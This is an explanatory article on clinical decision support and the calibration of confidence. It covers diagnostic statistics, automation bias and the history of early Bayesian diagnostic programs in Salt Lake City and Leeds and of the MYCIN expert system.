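# Expert systems in medicine and clinical decision support: use, adoption and the calibration of confidence

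## What does clinical decision support do, and what is calibrated confidence?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk estimate about a particular patient. It compares facts such as the patient's symptoms, test results and current drugs with medical knowledge or with the records of earlier patients. The clinician still makes the decision. Researchers have built such programs since about 1960, and hospitals now run many of them inside the electronic health record or the system doctors use to order drugs and tests.

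The advice often comes with a number or phrase indicating how likely it is to be right. Does this stated confidence match how often the program is right, and does the clinician give it the weight it deserves? The terms needed to answer these questions come from diagnostic testing, statistics and the psychology of automation, and the arithmetic is simple.

### What the clinician sees

A diagnostic program shows a ranked list of possible diseases or picks one category. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes one for damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. The user fills in 24 fields of symptoms and test results, and the program classifies the case as motor, sensory, mixed or normal, with 93% accuracy when compared with experts. Other programs recommend a treatment, such as a drug, a dose or an operation.

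Alerts interrupt clinicians at work. Most warn about drug orders, such as orders for two drugs that are dangerous together, and Sutton and colleagues count these warnings among the most widespread forms of decision support. Other alerts are reminders, such as those from an intensive care system that prompted nurses to measure blood glucose when the local protocol called for it. Episodes of low blood sugar became less common with that system.

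A risk score is a number, such as the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Imaging software marks a suspicious area on a scan. The newest form of decision support is an answer in ordinary language from a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text.

These displays differ in how much of the program's confidence they show. A risk score is a stated probability. A ranked list may show only the order, and an alert either appears or does not, without showing any probability behind it. Readers of a written answer may have only its tone to judge by. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026), a position paper with authors from a health software company, cites work in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-phrased answers that were not accurate or safe enough.

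The display also does not show how the program reached its result, and an alert can come from either of two designs. In some programs, people have written medical knowledge as if-then rules, such as "if the patient takes drug X and the doctor orders drug Y, show a warning." An expert system is a program that reasons from human experts' knowledge in this way. In other programs, developers instead fit a statistical or machine-learning model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and the model turns a new patient's data into a probability.

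A probability of 80% from a model fitted to data is based on frequencies in that data, so anyone with enough new patients can check it. A number in an expert system may instead record an expert's judgement of how strong the evidence is. The certainty factors in MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, were numbers of this kind.

### From a finding to a probability

The prior probability is a patient's probability of having the disease before any test. Without other information, it equals the share of similar patients who have the disease. A test result then raises or lowers this probability by an amount that depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

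*Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) discusses the case of an 80-year-old man with painful urination and a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. At the usual cut-off, the PSA test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%, so 72% of men with the cancer test positive, as do 7% of men without it. A positive result is therefore about 10.3 times (72 divided by 7) as common in men with the cancer as in men without it. This number is called the likelihood ratio.

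Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the prior. It is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Habibzadeh assumes a prior of 80% for a man of this age. The prior odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, the posterior odds are 4 × 10.3 = 41.2, and the probability is 41.2 / 42.2, or 98%. A negative result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.3, would have lowered the odds to 1.2, which is still a 55% chance of cancer.

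Suppose the man came from a group in which only 10% have the cancer. The same positive result would raise the odds from 0.11 to 1.14, a probability of 53%. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, has dropped from 98% to 53% although the test has not changed. Sensitivity is measured in people known to have the disease, so it does not by itself tell a doctor how likely a patient with a positive result is to have it. Experienced doctors adjust for how common a disease is without calculating. In Habibzadeh's example, a general practitioner and a cardiologist read a blood test for heart damage differently because heart attacks are more common among the cardiologist's patients.

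Real tests do not fit the formula exactly. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which specificity fell as the disease became more common, while sensitivity hardly changed.

### Turning a probability into a decision

The same measures apply to a program that produces a probability, once someone chooses a threshold for action. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, demonstrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before the patient has surgery. They applied it to 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. With a threshold of 10% for advanced rather than conservative surgery, the women fell into four groups:

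| ADNEX estimate | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or higher | 414 | 164 |
| Below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is 414 out of 434, or 95%. Specificity is 296 out of 460, or 64%, and the positive predictive value is 414 out of 578, or 72%.

A 10% threshold reflects a medical judgement that missing a cancer is so much worse than operating too extensively that surgeons should accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. When asked, clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Whatever threshold they choose, it works as intended only if the estimated risks are calibrated, so that about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have cancer.

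### Ranking well and being right about the number

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the condition above patients without it, whatever the exact probabilities. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ADNEX scored 0.91, which means that if one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour were chosen at random, there would be a 91% chance that the model gave the first woman the higher probability of malignancy.

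Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients it gives an 80% probability of having a condition have it. ADNEX did less well on this measure. Of the 894 women, 434 had cancer, 23% more than the roughly 353 its probabilities implied.

The two properties can come apart completely, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the patients. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.91. But now no woman's estimate exceeds 1%, none reaches the 10% threshold, and all 434 women with cancer would get the conservative operation. Any change that preserves the order can do damage of this sort. (It can also do good: recalibration, the adjustment of stated probabilities to fit observed outcomes, commonly works this way.)

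Smaller errors are easier to overlook. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation on 2 million patients, NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2 0.771, so a buyer who looked only at discrimination would have chosen NICE Framingham by a small margin. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206.

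Calibration is also not enough without discrimination. A program that gave every woman in the ADNEX data a 49% chance of cancer would be calibrated, since 49% of them had it, but it would be useless to a surgeon because it would not distinguish the women with cancer from those without. According to the 2024 paper, even good results on both measures don't show that a model should be used in the clinic, because neither measure accounts for how the harm of a missed cancer compares with that of an unnecessary operation.

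### Seeing and scoring calibration

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability, and the vertical axis shows the share of patients who turned out to have the condition. An analyst sorts the patients by stated probability, divides them into perhaps ten groups of equal size, and plots one point for each group. If the program is calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the program overestimated the risk, and points above it mean the program underestimated the risk. The ADNEX curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal. The diagram also shows when a program's estimates are too high in one range and too low in another, which an average would hide.

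The diagram cannot show whether a predicted risk is accurate for an individual patient. Suppose a program gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, and 20 of them have the disease. That point sits exactly on the diagonal, yet the group could consist of 50 patients whose real risk is 5% and 50 whose real risk is 35%, if the program ignores whatever distinguishes them. Van Calster and colleagues judge calibration for every combination of patient characteristics to be practically unachievable. A calibrated 20% therefore describes the group, and the doctor may know something about a particular patient that the program does not use.

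The Brier score puts the quality of the probabilities into one figure. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. Suppose a program gives 100 patients an 80% probability of a disease, and 60 of them have it. Each of the 60 contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each of the other 40 contributes 0.8² = 0.64:

(60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.28

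Had the program given 60% instead, the contributions would have been 0.16 and 0.36:

(60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24

The overconfidence worsened the score by 0.04, the square of the gap between 80% and 60%. The best-scoring single figure for these patients would have been 60%, so exaggerating a program's confidence can't improve its score.

The remaining 0.24 arises because the program gave all 100 patients the same number, which did nothing to separate the 60 from the 40. A program that gave the sick patients 100% and the healthy ones 0% would have scored 0. The Brier score therefore mixes calibration with discrimination, and it also depends on how common the disease is. Giving every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of them have the disease and 0.09 when one in ten does, although the second case shows no more skill. This makes the score good for comparing two programs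 on the same patients but poor for comparing programs across hospitals.

### The clinician's side of the number

A clinician's trust in a program can be well or badly calibrated, whether or not the program itself is. Take a program that is right in 80 of every 100 cases in which it gives a probability of 80%. The program is well calibrated, but a doctor who acts on all 100 answers without checking is treating 80% as certainty, and one who ignores them all is discarding useful information. A doctor can also use a badly calibrated program sensibly, for example by discounting a score that she has learned runs high.

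Trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which can be observed in people's decisions. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or they may distrust it but have to rely on it anyway.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Participants in the experiment behind *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* acted on false alerts and missed prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them. Omission errors are harder to notice in ordinary practice because there is no bad advice on record. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation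 in Health Care*, heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make automation bias more likely, and no known measure removes it reliably.

An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or recommendation, whether or not that decision is correct. Dismissing a warning that is irrelevant to the patient is good practice. Alert fatigue, however, can lead a clinician to dismiss a vital warning because the previous thirty were irrelevant. Reviewers cannot distinguish these cases from a count of overrides unless they also check whether each alert was right.

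Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is hard to measure. A doctor who has already settled on appendicitis when the program suggests it agrees with the program without relying on it. A high rate of correct decisions is weak evidence of appropriate reliance, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion from a program that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will have followed every one of its errors.

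Most researchers ask participants to decide first, then show them the program's advice and let them revise. The informative cases are those where the person and the program disagree and one of them is right. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures based on these cases: how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

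Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took this approach and ten used an older count based only on the advice and the final decision. The results are not interchangeable, because when a person and a program make the same mistake and the person sticks with it, the older count includes the case as over-reliance and Schemmer's measures leave it out. A further difficulty for medicine is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers.

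## How did the first statistical programs diagnose, and could their probabilities be trusted?

The earliest diagnostic programs extended Bayes' rule to handle a new patient's dozens of findings and several possible diseases at once. The idea goes back to *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), which analysed doctors' reasoning with symbolic logic, probability and value theory. Logic rules out the diseases that a patient's findings contradict, probability ranks the rest, and value theory weighs the possible results of treating or not treating them. Within two years a group in Salt Lake City had the probability part running on a computer.

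### Heart defects in Salt Lake City

In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues described a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease (heart defects present from birth) in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. They chose these defects partly because a catheter passed into the heart, or an operation, would later show which one the patient had, so they could check every diagnosis the program made.

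The program used a table with 33 rows, one for a normal heart and the rest for heart conditions. Its 50 columns were for findings such as the patient's age group, a blue tinge to the skin or a particular murmur. Each cell held the share of patients with that condition who had that finding. Another column gave the prior probability of each condition among patients referred to the laboratory, 10% of whom had normal hearts. Warner and his colleagues took the figures from published reports and from 1,035 of the laboratory's own patients. For rare defects with too few cases to count, they estimated the frequencies from how the defect affects the heart.

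The doctor ticked the findings on a list, and staff transferred the ticks to a punched card. For each condition, the program multiplied the prior by the frequency of every finding the patient had. For a finding the patient lacked, it multiplied by one minus the frequency. It then divided each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities added up to 100%. The 1961 paper has a small example with two diseases and three findings, of which the patient has the first and third:

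| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Finding 1 (present) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Finding 2 (absent) | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Finding 3 (present) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.0041 | 0.2464 |
| Share of the total | 1.7% | 98.3% |

Absent findings can change the diagnosis considerably. One adult patient had a narrowed valve between the heart and the lungs, which surgeons later confirmed. Using only the findings that were present, the program gave a different defect, tetralogy of Fallot, a probability of 61%. When absent findings were included, tetralogy dropped to 11% and the two forms of isolated narrowing rose to a combined 83%. That total would have been 97% if the patient had not complained of breathlessness when lying flat, a symptom that one doctor might record and another might not. Warner and his colleagues suspected that five of their 50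 findings, all complaints of this sort, did as much harm as good.

In the first 36 cases, the program's top diagnosis was right at least as often as that of three experienced cardiologists. *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Toronto, Veasy and Warner, 1963) reported a larger test, based on 202 examinations of 74 patients by three physicians. Each physician listed diagnoses with a probability for each, as the program did, and the program worked from that physician's own findings. On average, the physicians gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 61% and the program gave it 62%.

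The averages combine results that differed widely depending on who examined the patient. Using an experienced children's cardiologist's findings, the program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 73%, compared with 50% using the findings of a doctor still in training. The two doctors' own averages were 76% and 48%, so the program did about as well as the doctor who had examined the patient. In *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964) concluded that the program could match an experienced specialist, but the 1963 results suggest that it needed a specialist's examination to do so.

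The 1963 paper also contains an early check of calibration. For each disease, Toronto and his colleagues added up the program's probabilities over all 202 examinations and compared the total with the number of times the disease was present. The program gave "normal heart" an average probability of 24%, but 32% of the examinations were of patients with normal hearts. For atrial septal defect, a hole between the heart's upper chambers, the figures were 14% and 18%. The estimate for normal hearts was probably too low because the program started from a prior of 10%, based on earlier patients, and the findings did not raise it far enough.

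The printouts may also have been overconfident. The program listed only diseases to which it gave a probability of at least 1%, and the correct diagnosis was missing from the list in one examination out of ten. In the case of the narrowed valve, the listed diseases accounted for 97% of the probability, leaving 3% for all others. If that case was typical, the correct diagnosis was missing about three times as often as the probabilities implied. However, one printed case is weak evidence, and mistakes in the examination must have caused some of the omissions. The physicians left the correct diagnosis off their own lists slightly more often, in 12% of examinations.

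### The Leeds program, step by step

The best-known of these programs came from the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his group at the University of Leeds. It diagnosed the causes of acute abdominal pain, where a surgeon must decide within hours whether to operate. Appendicitis needs an operation, but about half of the patients in the Leeds wards had "non-specific" pain. Doctors never found a cause for it that needed surgery, and it mostly went away.

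Doctors taking a history or pressing on an abdomen often disagree about what they have found. When the Leeds researchers tested themselves at the start of their work, they disagreed as badly as earlier surveys had led them to fear. They then wrote agreed definitions, and *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis*, which covers 552 patients, reports that the disagreement fell quickly and considerably. Hasman's 1999 commentary on the Leeds work, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, adds that the group left out items that doctors interpreted too differently. The remaining items went onto a structured form, which the doctor filled in while taking the history and examining the patient.

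The group built the program's table from real patients whose final diagnoses they knew, at first about 600 of them. The table gave the frequency of every item on the form for each of seven disease categories: appendicitis, inflammation of the gallbladder, obstruction of the small bowel, inflammation of the pancreas, perforated ulcer, diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel) and non-specific pain.

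The calculation was the same multiplication as in Salt Lake City. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) described the system after some 2,000 cases. A research assistant typed the coded form into a terminal in the surgical department, and a large KDF9 computer at the other end of the line did the arithmetic. The output was a page in plain English with a probability for each category. The surgeon needed no mathematics to use it, but had to know that the computer was fallible and that its "diagnosis" was the most probable category. The Leeds group liked to compare the system to a stethoscope, which a doctor can disregard when it conflicts with everything else about the case.

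### The trials in Leeds

From January to December 1971 the group tried the program on 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The registrar, a surgeon in the middle years of training, provided the data when he first saw each patient. The researchers did not show the surgical team the program's answer and later compared it with the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation.

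The program's top category was right in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%. Registrars were right in 77.0% of the cases they saw, and house surgeons, the most junior doctors, in 72.2%. The comparison put the program at a disadvantage in two ways. Senior surgeons often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The group also counted as failures eight patients with diseases outside the seven categories and two for whom the clinicians could not agree on what to enter.

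But accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Of the senior clinicians' 62 errors, 27 were diagnoses of appendicitis in patients with non-specific pain, a mistake the program made only six times. An unsure surgeon may well diagnose appendicitis because waiting is dangerous, and this caution could explain part of the 12-point gap. It does not explain all of it, since the program also identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis, while the senior clinicians identified only 75.

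The trial revealed little about whether the probabilities were right. On average, the program gave the eventual diagnosis a probability of 84.7%. The Leeds group took this to mean that when the program was wrong, the right answer was usually its second choice. The average doesn't support that, because it would be about the same if the program had given the right disease an average of 92% in the 279 cases it got right and zero in the other 25. The average also doesn't show whether the program was calibrated.

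Building the table of frequencies was laborious, so several researchers proposed asking experienced doctors to estimate them instead. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, tested this on 472 patients. They ran every case twice, once with the frequencies from the 600 real patients and once with estimates from six clinicians. The program was significantly more effective than unaided clinicians when it used the real data, but its performance fell significantly when it used the estimates, as Hasman reports. The Leeds group decided that large surveys of real patients were still necessary. Both runs used the same formula and test patients, so the difference can only have come from the doctors' estimates of how common each finding is.

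The series had reached 552 patients when the trial closed in August 1972, probably including most of those already mentioned. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the program was right in 91.5% of them and the senior clinician in 81.2%. But the clinicians improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons performed far fewer operations that found nothing to treat. Both rates moved back towards their old levels after the trial.

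A second team at Leeds, new to the system, saw the same rise and fall with a simplified version. Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975), in *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, report that the accuracy of clinicians' own diagnoses, made before any help from the program, rose from 73% to 84% in the first five months. It dropped again when they stopped receiving the computer's feedback. De Dombal and his colleagues thought the improvement might have come from the constant feedback, along with the discipline of collecting data in a form that a computer could use.

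### The form, the feedback or the computer?

The largest study took place in eight English hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared 4,075 patients seen before the hospitals had the system with 12,662 seen afterwards. By then the program ran on desktop computers and used data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

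The junior doctor who saw each patient first made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst by the time of surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the program's effect from the effects of other changes introduced with it. Part of the gain came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The junior doctor wrote down no diagnosis in 14% of cases in the first period, which counted as an error, but in only 2% in the second. Doctors usually write something when they have a form to complete. However, firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common, so the doctors were not merely guessing more often.

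In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the package's parts. They divided 112 doctors into four groups. One group used only the structured forms, another used the forms and the computer, a third used the forms and received feedback on their own results, and the last had all three. Accuracy was 45.7% before the study and rose to 56.7% with the forms alone and 64.8% with the forms and the computer. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

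On these figures, the paper forms account for 11 of the 19 points gained by doctors who had both forms and the computer, and the computer accounts for the other eight. A regression analysis by the same researchers found the two contributions about equal. Either way, the computer helped, but half or more of the improvement came from the forms. Nothing in the study indicates that doctors were assigned to groups at random, so differences in keenness or ability between the groups may have distorted the split. Doctors with a computer ran the program themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where they were supposed to seek its advice, and a research assistant ran it in about another 30%.

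The form may help by reminding a tired junior doctor at night to ask about everything relevant, and by defining terms so that "tenderness" means the same thing from one patient to the next. Doctors in the last group also learned how their earlier patients had turned out, which they would often not have known otherwise. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977), doctors at Leeds used a structured case sheet and made their own diagnosis before the computer made one, so the "unaided" doctors already had the form's help.

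### The program away from home

A second, less noticed result of the eight-hospital study is that the program was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where the researchers knew both the final diagnosis and the program's answer. That is far below the 91.8% from 1971. Including cases that doctors had found too obvious to run raises the figure only to just over 70%.

Graham Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, reported worse results from testing the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. Its accuracy ranged from 48% to 59%, and that of an amended version from 56% to 62%, while the clinicians' accuracy was 65% at all three hospitals. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

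His numbers do not fully support this. He compared the program with the doctors, whereas the English study compared doctors who had the system with doctors who did not. A program that is right 60% of the time could still help a junior doctor who is right 46% of the time. But his results are very hard to reconcile with the hope that a program built on Leeds data would outdo senior surgeons wherever it was used. Meanwhile, the system was having practical difficulties in seven health districts of north-west England, as *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) describes.

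Adams and his colleagues attributed the large drop in accuracy to the doctors who supplied the data, who were registrars in 1971 and more junior in the later study. The Salt Lake City results fit this explanation, since the heart program did much worse with a trainee's findings than with a cardiologist's. Hasman also attributes the drop to differences between places. Family doctors send different patients to hospital, which changes the priors, and doctors use the same terms differently, which changes the frequencies in the table. He calls the program potentially dangerous where doctors interpret the terms differently, and says that doctors at new sites needed training before they could use it well.

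The choice of patients matters too. In the 1977 study, Wilson and his colleagues excluded 341 (22%) of the 1,537 people who came to the Leeds emergency department with apparent acute abdominal pain. These patients had been in pain for more than a week, had another identifiable condition that explained it, or were no longer in pain. The program would still have calculated probabilities for them. It could only divide 100% among its seven categories, so a patient whose condition fell outside them, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, would receive a confident-looking but wrong answer. The doctor had to recognise that the program did not apply to such a patient. The designers tried and failed to extend it to gynaecological disorders and indigestion.

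### Counting the same evidence twice

Even with perfect frequencies and a perfect examination, the multiplication can give the wrong probability, because it assumes that the findings are independent within each disease. Among patients with appendicitis, for example, those who have one finding must be no more likely than the others to have the next.

Take a disease with a prior probability of 20%, and two findings that each have a likelihood ratio of 4. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the findings are independent, the calculation is

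0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4, which is a probability of 80%.

Now suppose the second finding merely repeats the first, as when a form asks about the same symptom in two different ways. Everyone with the first finding also has the second, whether or not they have the disease, so learning of the second adds nothing. Its likelihood ratio, once the first is known, is 1:

0.25 × 4 × 1 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

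The program would still print 80%. Given five versions of the same finding, it would print 99.6%, although the correct probability would still be 50%.

Real findings usually overlap only partly. Suppose that among patients who already have the first finding, the second occurs in 80% of those with the disease and 40% of those without it. The second finding then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the correct probability is 67%. Such overlap is common because diseases vary in severity. A badly inflamed appendix tends to produce several signs together, while a mildly inflamed one may produce none.

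Warner and his colleagues warned in 1961 that redundant findings would falsely raise the probability of diseases in which those findings are common, and falsely lower it when the findings were absent. They merged clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, and severe blueness of the skin into one item because the two occur in the same patients. For findings that excluded one another, such as the three age groups, special rules kept the program from counting "not an infant" as further evidence when the patient was already recorded as an adult.

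Such precautions catch only the overlaps that a doctor can spot by reading the list. But Warner and his colleagues maintained that, given a correct table and accurate observations, the calculated probabilities would be correct. That is true only if the remaining findings are independent within each disease, and a table with one frequency per finding cannot show whether they are.

The assumption was a practical necessity. Without it, a program would need the frequency of every combination of findings in each disease. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, while Leeds had records of 600 patients.

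Double counting did less damage to the diagnoses than to the probabilities. It tends to push the probability of the leading disease towards 100% and the others towards zero, which often leaves the same disease in front. A program can therefore be right in 90% of cases and still give its diagnosis a probability of 99% in many of the cases it gets wrong. The early trials mostly counted how often the top diagnosis was right, which does not reveal this overconfidence.

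### Testing the numbers, and correcting them

In the second part of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis* (1978), Jørgen Hilden, Dik Habbema and Beth Bjerregaard studied whether a program's exact probabilities could be trusted. They treated this as a separate question from whether the program picked the right disease.

A statistical test of a program's stated probabilities assumes they are true and calculates how many diagnoses should then be right. If a program gives its leading diagnosis a 95% probability in each of 100 patients, about 95 of those diagnoses should be right. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about two (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 2.2). Chance could easily explain a result of 92, but 80 would be almost seven standard deviations too low, and the program's 95% should not be trusted.

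The same reasoning works when the probabilities differ from patient to patient, because one can add them up. In the Salt Lake City data, the program's probabilities for a normal heart add up to about 49 of the 202 examinations, but the true number was 64. The 202 examinations involved only 74 patients, so one unusual patient could count several times, and a formal test would have to allow for that.

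A test on the total can still miss errors that cancel out, which a calibration plot would reveal.

David Spiegelhalter, who was also the statistician on the eight-hospital study, and Robin Knill-Jones went on to the remedy. Their 1984 paper, *Statistical and Knowledge-based Approaches to Clinical Decision-support Systems*, concerns a program for patients with dyspepsia, or indigestion. They replaced the multiplication with addition by taking logarithms. The logarithm of a finding's likelihood ratio is its weight of evidence, which is positive if the finding favours the disease, negative if it counts against it and zero if it makes no difference:

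log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the weights

In the example above, the log prior odds are −1.39, and each of the two findings has a likelihood ratio of 4 and so a weight of +1.39. The sum is +1.39, which is again a probability of 80%. Addition makes the result easier to explain, because a doctor can read the weights for and against a diagnosis in two columns and see which findings produced the total.

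It also makes the overconfidence easier to correct. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones first calculated each weight separately, as if the findings were independent. They then applied logistic regression, which estimates a probability from several inputs at once, to the records of patients whose diagnoses they knew. The regression gives each weight a multiplier, which is generally below 1 where findings overlap, so those weights shrink.

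If the two findings in the example are exact copies, multipliers of one half reduce each weight to 0.69. The sum is −1.39 + 0.69 + 0.69, or about zero, which corresponds to the correct probability of 50%. For the findings that partly overlapped, multipliers of three quarters give the correct 67% when both are present.

This needs far less data than a table of every combination, since it estimates one extra number per finding. But each finding has the same multiplier in every patient, so the correction is right on average and may still make the probability too high or too low for a particular combination of symptoms. The regression also cannot detect that a junior doctor has misjudged a tender abdomen, or that the next hospital admits a different mix of patients. If the mix differs, someone has to recalibrate the program at that hospital, as developers now do with risk models.

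## How did rule-based expert systems reason, and what did their certainty numbers mean?

The Leeds group had found that its program did worse with clinicians' estimates than with counts from real patients. In the 1970s, computer scientists and doctors at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that relied mostly on such estimates. It recommended antibiotics for infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism. Nobody had counted enough patients to fill a Leeds-style table for every organism and circumstance, so the team asked infectious disease specialists for if-then rules instead. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Most of them carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 showing how strongly the evidence counted against or supported a conclusion.

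### From a goal to a question

Edward Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives several of the rules in English. One applies to an organism that the laboratory has seen but not yet named, and it amounts to this:

> If the organism's identity is still uncertain, its Gram stain is negative, it is shaped like a rod and it grows in air, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

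The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*. The program printed "strongly suggestive" for certainty numbers of 0.8 or more, "suggestive" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below 0.4.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working back from a goal to the facts needed to reach it. Every consultation began with the same goal rule: if some organism needs treatment, list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To determine whether an organism needed treatment, the program searched for rules with that conclusion. One of them required the organism to be causing significant disease. Several rules could establish that, including one for organisms found in a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could determine where the sample came from, so the program prompted the doctor to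 enter the site.

The questions therefore varied from patient to patient, and a doctor could type "WHY" to get the reason for one. For laboratory results, the program asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first.

Doctors could also say how sure they were of an answer by adding a whole number from −10 to 10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe chose whole numbers partly to discourage people from comparing them with probabilities. Suppose the Gram stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape has a certainty factor of 0.8 and growth in air has 0.6. The program took the lowest, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions held. It then multiplied this by the rule's own certainty factor, 0.8, to give the conclusion a certainty factor of 0.48.

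The program treated a condition with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as unknown and dropped the rule that depended on it. The team picked this threshold by trial and later defended it, in the chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, as a way to avoid pointless questions. If three rules in a row have certainty factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, even a definite answer at the start gives the final conclusion a certainty factor of only 0.196. This is below the threshold, so the program need not pursue that line of questioning.

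### Choosing drugs for several suspects

The rules usually pointed to several possible organisms. MYCIN ranked them by certainty factor and kept only those above the largest gap between neighboring values. With four organisms at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.25, for example, it would search for drugs to cover the first three.

Further rules listed drugs for each organism. The rule for *Bacteroides*, a kind of bacterium common in the gut, gave 0.99 to both clindamycin and chloramphenicol, 0.57 to erythromycin and less than 0.3 to two others. Other rules excluded drugs. One excluded five antibiotics, including vancomycin and erythromycin, if the patient had meningitis. The program then selected a drug or combination that covered all the likely organisms, checked it against the patient's allergies and other conditions, and calculated a dose.

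The program could add an organism to the list before a laboratory had grown it. Under one rule, it considered *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns. Other organisms also infect burns, but the specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The certainty factor thus reflected both the chance that an organism was present and the harm of missing it. In the ovarian cancer example, the model supplied a probability, and surgeons accounted for the harm separately when they chose a threshold.

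### Why not probabilities?

The team first planned to put ordinary probabilities on its rules. But the specialists described their evidence in phrases such as "lends credence to", and Bayes' rule requires priors and frequencies, much more than one number per rule. According to *The Certainty Factor Model*, an account of the method posted online in 2016, many artificial intelligence researchers had similar practical worries about probability at the time.

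A certainty factor also differs from a probability when a statement is negated. A doctor who gives streptococcus a probability of 0.7 must give "not streptococcus" a probability of 0.3, which may look like evidence against the diagnosis. A certainty factor of 0.7 for streptococcus implies −0.7 for "not streptococcus", so it lends the opposite no support.

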